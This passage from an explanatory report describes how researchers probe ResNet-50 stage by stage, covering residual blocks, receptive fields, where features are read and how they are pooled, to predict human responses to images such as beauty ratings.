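# Probing residual networks stage by stage to find which depths predict human responses to images

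## Residual networks, their stages and the idea of a probe

Stage-by-stage probing shows how far into an image-recognition network a human response to pictures becomes predictable. The network turns a picture into numbers through a long series of operations. Researchers record those numbers at several points in the series and, for each point, fit a simple statistical model that uses the recorded numbers to predict the response measured in people. They then compare how well the models predict the response to pictures left out of the fitting.

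For example, Brielmann and Pelli (2019), in *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, had 757 people rate photographs for beauty from 1 to 7. The photographs came from OASIS, an open set of 900 pictures of animals, objects, people and scenes. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, later tried to predict each picture's mean beauty rating from the numbers at each layer of 72 networks trained only to recognise objects. Prediction improved with depth, and the best layers were close to the end. One might expect this pattern if beauty depended on what the picture shows, whereas the early layers might do about as well as the late ones if it depended mostly on colour and fine texture.

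Those 72 networks came in many designs. Residual networks, or ResNets, suit the question well because they divide into a few stages of known size.

### From pixels to feature maps

ResNets are convolutional networks. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across its input. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the input values underneath and adds up the products. Each filter produces one grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values where the input resembles the filter's pattern. Stacked together, a layer's channels form a feature map of size height × width × channels. A filter that moves two positions at a time (a stride of 2) halves the height and width. Between convolutions, ResNets apply a nonlinearity called the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

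The receptive field of a number in a feature map is the region of the image that can affect it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width in pixels as

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the filter width of layer $l$ and $s_i$ the stride of layer $i$. Each layer widens the field by its filter width less one, multiplied by all the strides before it. The same 3×3 filter thus adds far more pixels late in a network than early.

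The network's weights start out random. In ImageNet pretraining, an optimisation procedure adjusts them until the network sorts photographs into object categories with few errors. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) used a version of ImageNet with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Frozen weights stay unchanged after this training, so a given photograph always produces the same features, and the human data do not affect those features.

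### The residual block

By 2015 engineers had good reason to want deeper networks, but adding layers past a certain depth made them less accurate. Kaiming He and colleagues trained "plain" networks, which stack convolutions one after another, and tested them on the ImageNet validation images. The 18-layer network misclassified 27.94% of the images and the 34-layer network 28.54%.

Overfitting cannot explain this, because the deeper network also made more errors on its own training images. If the 18 trained layers were copied into the deeper network and its remaining layers passed their input through unchanged, it would match the shallower network exactly. So a solution at least as good existed, but training failed to find it. He et al. call this the degradation problem.

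Their remedy was to make passing the input through the default. A residual block computes

$$y = x + F(x)$$

where $x$ is the block's input and $F$ stands for a few convolutions. The skip connection carries $x$ around the convolutions to the addition. If the best thing a block can do is leave its input alone, training only has to push the weights in $F$ towards zero, which is easier than teaching a stack of nonlinear layers to copy. A ReLU follows the addition, so the block output is strictly ReLU($x + F(x)$). With skip connections added and no extra parameters, the 18-layer network erred on 27.88% of images and the 34-layer network on 25.03%. Depth now helped.

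An ensemble of ResNets won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest. Victoria Bela reported in the *South China Morning Post* that an analysis had ranked the paper that introduced ResNets as the most-cited paper of the twenty-first century.

The addition requires $x$ and $F(x)$ to have the same shape. Where their shapes differ, the skip connection applies a linear 1×1 convolution to $x$ to make them match. ResNet-50, the 50-layer version, has sixteen blocks in four stages and needs this convolution only in the first block of each stage. In the other twelve blocks, the skip connection passes $x$ on unchanged.

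He and colleagues designed two kinds of block. The basic block, used in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, has two 3×3 convolutions. The bottleneck block, used in ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, has three convolutions and limits the computation needed for training. In the first stage of ResNet-50, for instance, a 1×1 convolution reduces 256 channels to 64, a 3×3 convolution processes those 64, and another 1×1 convolution restores 256. Only the 3×3 convolution combines information from neighbouring positions.

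### The layout of ResNet-50

ResNet-50 is the version used most often in studies of human responses. The 50 is the number of layers with weights on the main path: one convolution at the start, three in each of sixteen blocks, and a final classifying layer. The sizes below are for the usual input of 224×224 pixels. The receptive fields come from applying Araujo and colleagues' formula to the original design.

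| Part | Contents | Output (height × width × channels) | Numbers per image | Receptive field at the end, in pixels | Label in He and colleagues | Label in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem | 7×7 convolution, then max pooling, each with stride 2 | 56×56×64 | 200,704 | 11 | conv1, plus the pooling at the start of conv2_x | conv1, maxpool |
| Stage 1 | 3 blocks | 56×56×256 | 802,816 | 35 | conv2_x | layer1 |
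| Stage 2 | 4 blocks | 28×28×512 | 401,408 | 99 | conv3_x | layer2 |
| Stage 3 | 6 blocks | 14×14×1024 | 200,704 | 291 | conv4_x | layer3 |
| Stage 4 | 3 blocks | 7×7×2048 | 100,352 | 483 | conv5_x | layer4 |
| Head | average over all positions, then classifier | 2,048 averages, then 1,000 category scores | | whole image | average pool, fc | avgpool, fc |

Max pooling, in the stem, keeps the largest value in each small window. From one stage to the next, the height and width halve while the channels double, so the total number of values halves. The output of stage 1 has more than five times as many values as the image, which has 150,528 (three colour values per pixel).

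The receptive field of the first convolution is 7 pixels wide. The pooling window is 3 wide and follows a stride of 2, so it adds 2 × 2 = 4 pixels, which makes 11. After pooling, neighbouring positions are four pixels apart, so each 3×3 convolution in stage 1 adds 2 × 4 = 8 pixels. The stage's three blocks, with one such convolution each, bring the total to 35. By the end of stage 3, the receptive field is wider than the image.

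These are upper limits. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the pixels with a real influence fill only a fraction of the theoretical field, and that this influence falls away from the centre in a bell shape. Still, features in later stages of a ResNet have been through more processing and can also draw on more of the picture. Later stages could therefore be better at predicting a human response that depends on the whole scene solely because their features draw on more of it.

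Two networks called ResNet-50 can also differ in detail. In PyTorch, a software library that many researchers use, *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* puts the stride of 2 in a different convolution of the block than the original paper does. The output sizes stay the same, but the formula then gives receptive fields of 35, 91, 267 and 427 pixels. PyTorch also offers two sets of ImageNet weights for this architecture, from two training recipes, with accuracies of 76.1% and 80.9%. The description "an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50" therefore does not identify which weights a study used.

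Stage names also differ between sources, which causes more confusion. He et al. call the stages conv2_x to conv5_x because conv1 is the first convolution, so some writers count five stages. PyTorch calls them layer1 to layer4, although each "layer" is a stage containing many layers. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026) extends PyTorch's scheme and reads features at "layer1.0", the first block of the first stage. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) lists a stem followed by conv1 to conv4, so its conv4 is evidently the last stage, whereas conv4_x in He et al. is the second to last. From here on, this report numbers the stages 1 to 4, as in the table's first column, and does not count the stem as a stage.

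### Probes, human targets and depth profiles

A probe, or readout, is a simple model that predicts some quantity from the features at one depth of a frozen network. The term comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who also ran the first linear probes of ResNet-50. They compare probes to thermometers placed at many points of a system: each has adjustable parts of its own, and none may disturb what it measures. Their probes predicted the object categories that the network had learned. For a rating, a linear probe at depth $k$ has the form

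$$\hat{y} = w_k \cdot h_k + b_k$$

where $h_k$ is the list of features that the image produces at that depth, and the weights $w_k$ and constant $b_k$ are the only things the researcher fits.

Each layer of a network computes its output from the layer before, so no layer can add information about the image. Alain and Bengio state this with the data processing inequality: if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $Z$ cannot carry more information about $X$ than $Y$ does. A probe can still do better late in a network than early, because later layers can arrange the information in a form that is easier to extract. The raw bytes of a lion photograph contain everything in the displayed picture, yet a person would have to see the picture to notice the lion quickly. A linear probe is limited in a similar way, because it can only weight features and add them up. Its accuracy therefore measures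 how readily a simple model can extract the quantity from the features, and a low score at stage 1 does not mean that the information is missing there.

The human target is the measurement from people that the probe predicts, such as a mean rating, a memory score, a judgement of similarity or a brain response. In the beauty example, each photograph was rated by between 104 and 368 people, and the target is its mean rating. These means range from 1.0 to 6.83.

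Targets like this one are specific to the question people answered. Photographs of a tornado and of fireworks had nearly the same mean beauty ratings (5.66 and 5.67), but their mean pleasantness ratings were 2.70 and 5.95. Such targets also describe a group more than any one person. When Brielmann and Pelli had people rate images repeatedly, shared taste accounted for 19% of the variance in beauty ratings and personal taste for 58%. A probe that predicts the mean perfectly could therefore still predict a given individual's ratings poorly.

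A depth profile plots the accuracy of the probes against the depth of the features. For a ResNet read at the end of each stage, it has four points. Their spacing depends partly on how depth is measured, because the stages contain different numbers of blocks. Counted in blocks, the stages of ResNet-50 end 19%, 44%, 81% and 100% of the way through the network. Conwell and colleagues, whose networks had different numbers of layers, used relative depth, which is a layer's position divided by the total number of layers. It runs from 0 at the start of every network to 1 at the end. The choice of measure can change how steep a rise in accuracy looks.

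### Why ResNets are still in use

*Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (Kang, 2026) describes a shift from convolutional networks to transformers that has reshaped computer vision. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and can combine information across all of them, starting in the first layer. Researchers who want the best prediction of human responses would no longer start with a ResNet. In Conwell and colleagues' survey, the best predictor of the ratings was a transformer trained to match images with captions, and the best purely visual network was a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design.

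Yet ResNet-50 keeps appearing in studies from 2026, mostly as a standard of comparison. *Local learning is all you need* (2026) compares it with a new kind of brain-inspired network and reads ResNet-50's activations after each block. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* picks ResNet-50 and a vision transformer because earlier work has studied both extensively. It also uses versions of each trained on category labels, on captions, or on images alone. These versions seem to me the better reason for the choice, because when the architecture is held constant, a difference between two depth profiles has to come from the training.

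Conwell and colleagues used an even more closely matched set of 24 networks from a project called Taskonomy. All have the ResNet-50 encoder and were trained on the same 4.5 million indoor scenes, but each learned a different task, such as finding edges, estimating depth or recognising objects. The drawback of this control is that all 24 predicted the ratings substantially less well than ResNet-50s trained on more varied photographs.

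Newer designs have a less clear advantage in predicting brain responses than their record in computer vision would suggest. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared a broad range of vision models with activity in human visual cortex and found that very different designs reached comparable scores. The best models predicted a person's brain activity about as well as another person's brain activity does, which leaves little room for a better architecture to score higher on that test.

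*Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) found that convolutional networks and transformers matched EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp, about equally well in their early layers, but that transformers matched them better in the deep layers. The paper suggests that convolutional classifiers may lose information about brain responses as they compress their features towards fixed categories. If so, a drop in how well stage 4 of a ResNet predicts human responses could reflect compression towards the 1,000 ImageNet categories more than anything about human vision.

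## Where in each stage to read the features

A typical block of ResNet-50 performs ten operations, and the network has sixteen blocks, so researchers could record features at well over a hundred points. They usually record them at four, after the last block of each stage.

Reading the features from the last block of each stage is mostly a practical choice. All the blocks in a stage produce maps of the same height, width and number of channels, so taking the last one does not change how many features the probe receives. The last block's output also reflects all of the stage's processing and is the next stage's only input. Four probes also take little computation to fit and compare. One pass of an image through the network produces every feature map, but storing the maps takes space. At four bytes per number, the four stage outputs for the 900 OASIS photographs take up about 5.4 gigabytes,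 and the outputs of all sixteen blocks take up about 20.

### A convention from object detection

The convention comes from engineering work on finding objects in photographs. In *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection*, Lin, Dollár and colleagues (2016) wanted to detect both large and small objects. A network's late maps are good for recognising objects but have few positions, while its early maps have many positions but simpler features. A feature pyramid network takes one map from each stage and passes information from the late maps to the early ones.

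"Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection" builds its pyramid from one map per stage. It defines a stage as the layers that produce maps of the same size and uses the output of the last layer, because "the deepest layer of each stage should have the strongest features". For ResNets, this is the output of each stage's last residual block. The paper calls these outputs C2 to C5, after He and colleagues' names for the stages, and leaves out the stem because its map takes up too much memory.

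Lin and colleagues expected the deepest layer of each stage to have the strongest features, but their experiments compared stages with one another, not blocks within a stage. The part of their detector that proposes object locations did no better with only the stage 4 map than with only the stage 3 map, which they attributed to a trade-off between coarser resolution and stronger features. With the full pyramid, it found 8.0 percentage points more of the objects than with the stage 3 map alone, and 12.9 points more of the small ones. "Strongest" also meant strongest for recognising objects, so the features that best predict a judgement about colour or sharpness could lie elsewhere.

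Software has since made the convention easy to follow. According to Hugging Face's *timm documentation*, timm, a widely used library of image networks, returns five feature maps from most models by default, and the first usually has a stride of 2, which makes it half the image's height and width. Stage 1 of a ResNet already has a stride of 4, so the extra map has to come from the stem. This is one reason some studies have four reading points and others five.

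### Convolution output or block output

Papers sometimes describe features as coming from the "last convolutional layer" of a stage. This phrase can mean two different things in a ResNet, though it is clear enough in a plain network.

The "last layer" of a stage can mean either the final convolution inside its last block or that block's output. Between the two, batch normalisation shifts and rescales each channel, an addition brings in the block's input $x$, and a ReLU follows. The final convolution's output therefore contains only the correction $F(x)$, before normalisation has rescaled it, while the block output contains the running total, including what earlier blocks passed along.

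The last convolution's output and the block's output can rank the same images in opposite orders. Suppose a channel enters the last block with a value of 5 for a portrait and 1 for a landscape, and the block adds corrections of −1 and +1, respectively. The landscape then has the higher value at the convolution (+1 against −1), but the portrait has the higher value at the block output (4 against 2). A probe could therefore need a negative weight on this channel at one reading point and a positive weight at the other.

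The difference also affects what a low score means. Alain and Bengio argue that later layers cannot add information about the image. This holds from one block output to the next, because everything the later block receives passes through the earlier output. It does not hold for a block's final convolution, because the skip connection goes around it and information missing from the convolution's output can still be present one step later.

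The table lists the main reading points in the last block of stage 4, with their PyTorch names. PyTorch numbers blocks from zero, so `layer4.2` is the third block.

| Operation | Name in PyTorch | Output | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1×1 convolution, after normalisation and ReLU | `layer4.2.relu` | 7×7×512 | an intermediate step of the correction |
| 3×3 convolution | `layer4.2.conv2` | 7×7×512 | an intermediate step of the correction |
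| Final 1×1 convolution | `layer4.2.conv3` | 7×7×2048 | the correction before normalisation |
| Normalisation | `layer4.2.bn3` | 7×7×2048 | the correction, $F(x)$ |
| Addition | `layer4.2.add` | 7×7×2048 | $x + F(x)$ |
| Final ReLU | `layer4.2.relu_2`, or just `layer4` | 7×7×2048 | the block output |

The last four outputs have the same shape, so a researcher can't tell from the size of the data that they have read the wrong one. The names are also easy to confuse. PyTorch's *feature extraction* guide explains that the software adds a number to the name when a block repeats an operation. The block uses its ReLU three times, so `layer4.2.relu` is the first use, inside the correction, and `layer4.2.relu_2` is the block output. The name `layer4` is safer because PyTorch resolves it to the last operation in the stage.

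Once training is over, normalisation shifts and scales each channel by fixed amounts. If the researcher standardises the features before fitting (subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation), a linear probe will make the same predictions from `conv3` as from `bn3`. Standardising cannot undo the addition or the ReLU, so reading the features before rather than after either step can change the probe's predictions.

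Published descriptions often leave unclear where in a stage the features were read. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* describes "five different depths" for its ResNet-50s but lists six names, including conv1 to conv4. The names don't make clear whether "conv4" is a convolution or a block output. Other researchers deliberately read features inside the block. In a study of shape and category in the brain, for example, they used only the 3×3 convolutions.

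### Flattening or averaging the map

A feature map has a value for every channel at every position, and a linear probe needs a single list of numbers. Researchers can flatten the map, which means putting all of its values into one long list, or they can average each channel over all positions and keep one number per channel. For the block outputs of ResNet-50, the two methods give very different lists:

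| Stage | Positions | Numbers when flattened | Numbers when averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,136 | 802,816 | 256 |
| 2 | 784 | 401,408 | 512 |
| 3 | 196 | 200,704 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 49 | 100,352 | 2,048 |

The number of flattened features halves from each stage to the next, while the number of averaged features doubles. The stage 1 probe therefore has eight times as many predictors as the stage 4 probe with flattening, and an eighth as many with averaging.

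The number of predictors affects how well a probe can do. Suppose a researcher fits probes to 720 of the OASIS photographs and keeps 180 for testing. With averaged features, the probe has fewer predictors than photographs at stages 1 and 2, and more at stages 3 and 4. With flattened features, it has more than a hundred predictors per photograph at every stage. A linear probe with that many predictors and no regularisation can usually match all 720 ratings exactly and still predict new ones badly. Researchers can regularise the probe or equalise the number of predictors across stages, but if predictions from averaged features improve with depth, the growing number of predictors might still explain part of the improvement.

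Averaging also discards information about where in the picture each feature occurred and how it was spread, and it discards more from the early stages. At stage 1 it replaces 3,136 values per channel with one, and at stage 4 it replaces 49. A strong response in a small area can have the same average as a weak response across the whole picture. In stage 4, for example, a channel with a value of 49 at one position and 0 at the other 48 has the same average as a channel with a value of 1 everywhere.

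The network averages the stage 4 map before it classifies an image, so training directly shapes those averages to tell categories apart. Averaging at stages 1 to 3 is the researcher's choice, and training doesn't shape those averages in the same way. This is another reason to expect averaged features to favour the last stage.

Malu, Bapi and Indurkhya (2017), in *Learning Photography Aesthetics with Deep CNNs*, offer some evidence on how much losing location through averaging matters for human judgements. They took the feature maps after the final ReLU of each of ResNet-50's sixteen blocks, averaged each map over position, and joined the averages to predict people's ratings of photographs. At least five people had rated each photograph for overall appeal and for attributes such as colour and composition. On 1,000 test photographs, the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings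 was 0.689 for overall appeal and 0.681 for vivid colour. It was only 0.178 for the rule of thirds, which concerns where the main elements sit in the frame, and 0.186 for the balance between elements.

Malu and colleagues suggest that averaging and resizing every photograph to a square could explain the weak scores. But they also tested an older network whose later layers can give each position its own weights, and it reached only 0.225 for the rule of thirds and 0.220 for balance. The two networks differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but the loss of location information seems to explain only a small part of the weak scores. Noisy ratings or too few training examples might explain more. Their model is also not strictly a probe, because they continued to train the ResNet on the ratings.

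In *Deep Neural Network for Blind Visual Quality Assessment of 4K Content*, Lu, Sun and colleagues (2022) used one reading per stage of a ResNet-18 to predict how good very high-resolution images look to people. They averaged the four stage outputs to 64, 128, 256 and 512 numbers and joined these into a list of 960. They wanted the early stages because perceived quality depends on fine detail as well as on content, but more than half of the numbers in the list come from stage 4 and only 7% from stage 1.

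A compromise is to average within the cells of a coarse grid. Reducing every map to 7×7 positions gives 12,544, 25,088, 50,176 and 100,352 predictors for the four stages. All four then keep the same amount of detail about location, but the later stages still have more predictors.

### Reading more than four points

Researchers who want a finer profile can read the output of every block, which gives sixteen points in ResNet-50 instead of four. All blocks within a stage produce the same number of features, however the researcher converts feature maps to vectors. If prediction improves from the first block of stage 3 to the sixth, a larger number of features cannot be the cause. Between stages, the number of features differs, which could affect how well they predict responses.

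Alain and Bengio read ResNet-50's features at the addition point in each block. They wanted to know whether successive blocks refine the same representation gradually or change it more fundamentally, which they could not tell from one reading per stage. At one point inside stage 2, their probe misclassified 79% of the validation images. Probes at deeper points made fewer errors.

The densest scheme reads every operation. Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, measured all 175 layers of their version of ResNet-50, which counts normalisations, additions and nonlinearities as layers. They focused on the sixteen addition points, because the paths through the network meet there. Instead of fitting a probe, they calculated how far apart images of different categories lie compared with images of the same category. Their generalised discrimination value is

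$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\left(\bar{d}_{\text{within}} - \bar{d}_{\text{between}}\right)$$

where $D$ is the number of features, $\bar{d}_{\text{within}}$ is the mean distance between two images of the same category (averaged over categories), and $\bar{d}_{\text{between}}$ is the mean distance between images of two different categories (averaged over pairs of categories). Before measuring distances, they standardise each feature and halve it. The value is 0 when the labels are random and approaches −1 when the categories separate well. In their tests with artificial data, two clearly separate clusters scored −0.72 and two heavily overlapping ones −0.14. Dividing by $\sqrt{D}$ makes layers of different sizes comparable, which is useful in a network where the size changes from stage to stage.

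Schilling and colleagues trained networks simpler than ResNet-50, made of fully connected layers, on several sets of images. In these networks, category separation went through a phase of rapid improvement as the layers got deeper. They found no such phase in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on a subset of Caltech-101, a collection of photographs with different categories. Their separation value, which is lower when categories are better separated, changed sharply only in the last two layers. It dropped in the layer that computes the category scores and rose again in the layer that turns those scores into probabilities. They attribute the missing phase to the complexity of the photographs and to the mismatch between the two sets of categories.

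This need not conflict with Alain and Bengio's result, in which probes improved with depth at the same kind of reading point. The two tests used different photographs and categories, and they also measured different things. A probe can give large weights to a few useful channels and little or none to the rest. The discrimination value counts every standardised feature equally, so a few informative channels among thousands would hardly change it. The categories could therefore become much easier to separate with a linear probe while the average distances stay nearly the same.

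Schilling and colleagues argue that adding a classifier to a hidden layer disturbs the network, which is partly why they prefer their own measure. Probing a frozen network avoids this problem, but they are right that a probe's accuracy depends on both the features and the probe.

### Changing the module as well as the depth

A much larger study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the block output is the best place to read the features. It included more than 144,000 evaluations of linear probes on vision and language models, nearly 90,000 of them on vision transformers. The vision part covered 15 models with 22 million to 7 billion parameters, and 18 sets of labelled images.

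A transformer block also adds corrections to a running total, but it does so twice. The first comes from attention, which combines information across patches of the image. The second comes from a feedforward network, which processes each patch separately. One linear layer usually widens the list of features, a nonlinearity follows, and another linear layer narrows the list. Odonnat and colleagues read the features at eight points in every block: the two normalisations, the attention output, the three steps of the feedforward network and the two additions. At each point they averaged the features over all patches, standardised them and fitted a classifier. Their baseline was the usual choice, the output of the last block.

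The block output was seldom the best place to read the features. Across the 270 combinations of model and dataset, the best pair of depth and reading point used the block output in 5.9% of cases and the point just after the feedforward nonlinearity in 64.8%. Gains over the baseline reached about 10 percentage points, though most were smaller. For the four models with 307 million parameters, the best pair added 1.7 to 4.4 points on average.

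Trying every depth but always reading the block output would give 31.9% of the available gain on average. Reading after the nonlinearity would give 41.9% in the last block, with no search, and 78.1% at the best depth. Reading after the nonlinearity in the last block beat the baseline in 63.7% of the combinations, but it lowered average accuracy from 61.8% to 55.2% for ViT-B, the smallest model trained on category labels. In ViT-B, reading at the same point in earlier blocks often did better than the baseline.

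These gains are upper bounds because Odonnat and colleagues chose the best pair of depth and reading point by test accuracy, which inflates the result, especially when there are many candidates. In a 12-block model, a search over depth alone has 12 candidates and a search over both depth and reading point has 96, so some of the joint search's advantage must come from this inflation. The inflation cannot explain why one reading point won nearly two-thirds of the time.

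The number of features might also explain the gain, because there are often four times as many after the nonlinearity as in the block output. Odonnat and colleagues tested this by probing just before the nonlinearity, where there are as many features as after it. They found that these probes did worse than the baseline, and concluded that the number of features alone does not explain the gain. But in the model with 1,024 features per block output, the 4,096 features before the nonlinearity are all weighted sums of 1,024 others, so a linear probe can't fit anything with them that it couldn't fit with those 1,024. After the nonlinearity, the 4,096 features can vary independently, so the gain could still come from having more independent features.

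The reading point mattered most for images unlike the models' training images. The available gains were small for ordinary photographs of objects and larger for sketches and drawings, and they tended to increase with dataset difficulty (rank correlation 0.87). When Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on increasingly corrupted ones, the best depth moved earlier.

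The main lesson for ResNets is that the reading point within a block can matter as much as the depth, so a study should state it exactly and, where possible, try more than one. The specific recommendation does not carry over, because ResNet blocks are built differently from transformer blocks. The closest match to the transformer's best reading point is the ReLU before the final convolution of a bottleneck block. At stage 4, this ReLU has 512 channels, a quarter of the block output's 2,048, whereas the transformer's best point has more features than its block output. A ResNet also applies a ReLU after its addition, so its block output, unlike a transformer's, has already passed through a nonlinearity. Every probe in the study predicted category labels, so it is an open question whether the reading point matters as much for beauty ratings or memory scores.

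### What four points can miss

Reading features only at the end of each of the four stages can miss a peak within a stage. In ResNet-50, the ends of stages 2 and 3 are six blocks apart, which is more than a third of the network. If a rating were easiest to predict from the third block of stage 3 and harder to predict by the sixth, the profile would show only the lower value from the sixth block, and stage 2 or stage 4 might seem to be the best depth. A steady rise across the six blocks would also look the same as a sudden jump in one of them.

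The four points also leave out the stem. Its features depend on regions at most 11 pixels wide, whereas those at the end of stage 1 have been through three blocks and depend on regions up to 35 pixels wide. If a response depends mainly on fine texture or local colour, a profile that starts at the end of stage 1 could miss the rise in accuracy and show only a plateau or a decline.

Reading the features at only four points also makes it hard to say why prediction improves. Between the ends of stages 2 and 3, the number of channels doubles, the number of positions falls to a quarter, the receptive field grows from 99 to 291 pixels, and the image passes through six more blocks. An extra reading after the first block of stage 3 would separate some of these changes, because that block makes the whole change in channels and positions. Any improvement over the other five blocks would have to come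 from further processing or a larger receptive field, while an improvement in the first block alone could simply reflect the change in channels and positions.

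## What skip connections carry from one stage to the next

The output of a residual block combines the block's input with a correction the block computes. A probe at the end of a stage therefore receives both features from earlier stages and features computed in that stage, and a researcher can't tell from a good score which of them the probe used. How much of the earlier features remains depends mainly on the ReLU after each addition and the projection at the start of each stage.

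### The running total within a stage

Let $x_l$ be the input to block $l$ and $F_l(x_l)$ the correction that the block computes from it. If nothing follows the addition, the next block receives $x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$. The block after that receives $x_{l+2} = x_l + F_l(x_l) + F_{l+1}(x_{l+1})$. Continuing to any later block $L$ in the same stage gives

$$x_L = x_l + \sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F_i(x_i)$$

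*Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) derives this equation to explain why very deep ResNets can be trained. The features at one depth equal the features at any earlier depth plus every correction in between. In a plain network, each layer multiplies its input by a new matrix of weights, so early features reach later layers only after being multiplied by all those matrices and passed through the nonlinearities between them.

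The prediction of a linear probe splits in the same way. With probe weights $w$ and constant $b$,

$$\hat{y} = b + w \cdot x_l + \sum_{i=l}^{L-1} w \cdot F_i(x_i)$$

Suppose a probe at the end of a stage predicts a beauty rating of 5.2 for a photograph, and the probe's constant term is 4.0. Of the remaining 1.2 points, 0.9 might come from the features that entered the stage and only 0.3 from all the stage's blocks combined.

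The equation needs two conditions. The skip connection has to pass its input on unchanged, and nothing may alter the sum after the addition. The original ResNet breaks the second condition in every block, because a ReLU follows the addition. Setting a negative number to zero amounts to adding its size back, so the ReLU contributes a term of its own:

$$x_L = x_l + \sum_{i=l}^{L-1} \left(F_i(x_i) + t_i\right), \qquad t_i = \max\left(0,\; -x_i - F_i(x_i)\right)$$

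The extra term $t_i$ is zero wherever the sum is positive. Where the sum is negative, the ReLU sets the channel to 0, which erases its earlier value. For example, if a channel starts at 5 and two blocks add −7 and +3, the plain sum is 1. With the ReLU, the channel falls to −2, is set to 0, and ends at 3. It would also have ended at 3 if it had started at 6, so the starting value can't be recovered from the final one.

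The ReLU after each addition changes the sum only when it is negative. A block's input is never negative, because it has already been through a ReLU, so the sum falls below zero only when the correction is strongly negative. He and colleagues found that training a 164-layer network adjusted the weights until the sums were more often positive and the ReLU did not change them. In a network of about 1,000 layers, the ReLU set sums to zero more often. The researchers then moved normalisation and the ReLU to the start of the correction, a design called pre-activation, so that within a stage only the corrections change the running total. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, this lowered the error of a 1,001-layer network from 7.61% to 4.92%, but it lowered the error of a 110-layer network only from 6.61% to 6.37%.

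PyTorch's ResNet-50 keeps the ReLU after the addition, so each block's output is only approximately a running total. It is easy to check how close the approximation is by counting the zeros in a block's output, because nearly every zero marks a place where the ReLU replaced a negative sum.

### What crosses a stage boundary

The first block of stages 2, 3 and 4 also breaks the first condition. Its skip connection applies a 1×1 convolution with a stride of 2, so the block computes $W_s x_l + F_l(x_l)$ before its ReLU, and the running total restarts from the projection $W_s x_l$. He and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation doesn't strictly hold there and suggest applying it separately to each group of blocks with the same feature map size.

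At the boundary between stages 1 and 2 of ResNet-50, the projection turns 256 channels into 512 weighted sums of them. These sums can preserve everything the 256 channels held at a given position, though no channel keeps its old meaning. The stride discards more, because it makes the projection skip three of every four positions in the map. *Improved Residual Networks for Image and Video Recognition* (2020) describes this as a significant loss of information and proposes taking the largest value in each 3×3 window before mixing the channels.

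Probably less than 75% of the information is lost, because the receptive fields of neighbouring positions overlap heavily and the skipped values partly repeat the kept ones. In PyTorch's version, the block's 3×3 convolution also covers the skipped positions and can include their content in the correction. In the original design, the block's first 1×1 convolution has the stride, so both routes skip the same positions and discard the values there.

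Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, measured how much of a block's input appears in its output, channel by channel. For each channel in seven of ResNet-18's eight blocks, an optimisation procedure generated one image that strongly activates the input arriving over the skip connection and another that strongly activates the correction. The mix ratio is the block output's response to the first image divided by its response to the second. A ratio near 1 means that the output responds to both images. A high ratio means that the input passes through mostly unchanged, and a low ratio means that the correction overwrites it.

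Overwriting dominated in all three blocks that start a new stage with a stride, even though Longon measured the input there after its projection. The other blocks had a more even spread, except for the last, where every channel had a ratio below 0.25. Longon suggests that the input and the correction represented much the same features in that block, which would make the input redundant. The method relies on synthetic images and on the centre of the map, so it doesn't measure how much of an ordinary photograph's information gets through. ResNet-18 also has only two blocks per stage, while ResNet-50 has up to six and so has more room to carry features unchanged between stage boundaries.

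Adding connections that bypass the boundaries between stages can show whether those boundaries hold back useful information. López and Triesch (2025), in *Hierarchical Residuals Exploit Brain-Inspired Compositionality*, added projections from every earlier group of blocks to every later one in small 18-layer networks. On the 100-category CIFAR-100 dataset, the accuracy of their ResNet rose from 60.83% to 62.22%, while an ordinary ResNet with the same number of extra parameters reached 61.25%. The projections helped a plain network more, raising its accuracy from 55.55% to 58.74%. The standard boundaries therefore seem to let through most of what later stages need to recognise objects. These results don't show whether the boundaries also let through the information needed to predict beauty ratings, which nobody trained the network to keep.

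These details make the stage a more natural unit than the layer. Within a stage, each channel keeps the same running total from block to block, so a researcher can subtract its value in one block's output from its value in the next. That subtraction is meaningless across a stage boundary, where each channel becomes a new mixture on a coarser grid. A single convolution inside a block is a poor unit because its output is only part of what the network passes on.

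### Three readings of a ResNet

The traditional view is that each layer of a deep network replaces its input with a more abstract representation, moving from edges to shapes to objects. If so, removing a layer should break the network, because the next layer would receive features unlike any it received in training.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, proposed that a ResNet is a collection of many paths, most of them fairly short. Two blocks, numbered 0 and 1, are enough to see the idea:

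$$x_2 = x_0 + F_0(x_0) + F_1\left(x_0 + F_0(x_0)\right)$$

The input can reach the output through neither block, through block 0 alone, through block 1 alone, or through both. That makes four paths, and every further block doubles the number. Sixteen blocks, as in ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, give $2^{16} = 65{,}536$. One of these paths goes through all sixteen blocks and 12,870 go through exactly eight. (In ResNet-50, a path that skips the first block of a stage still goes through its projection.)

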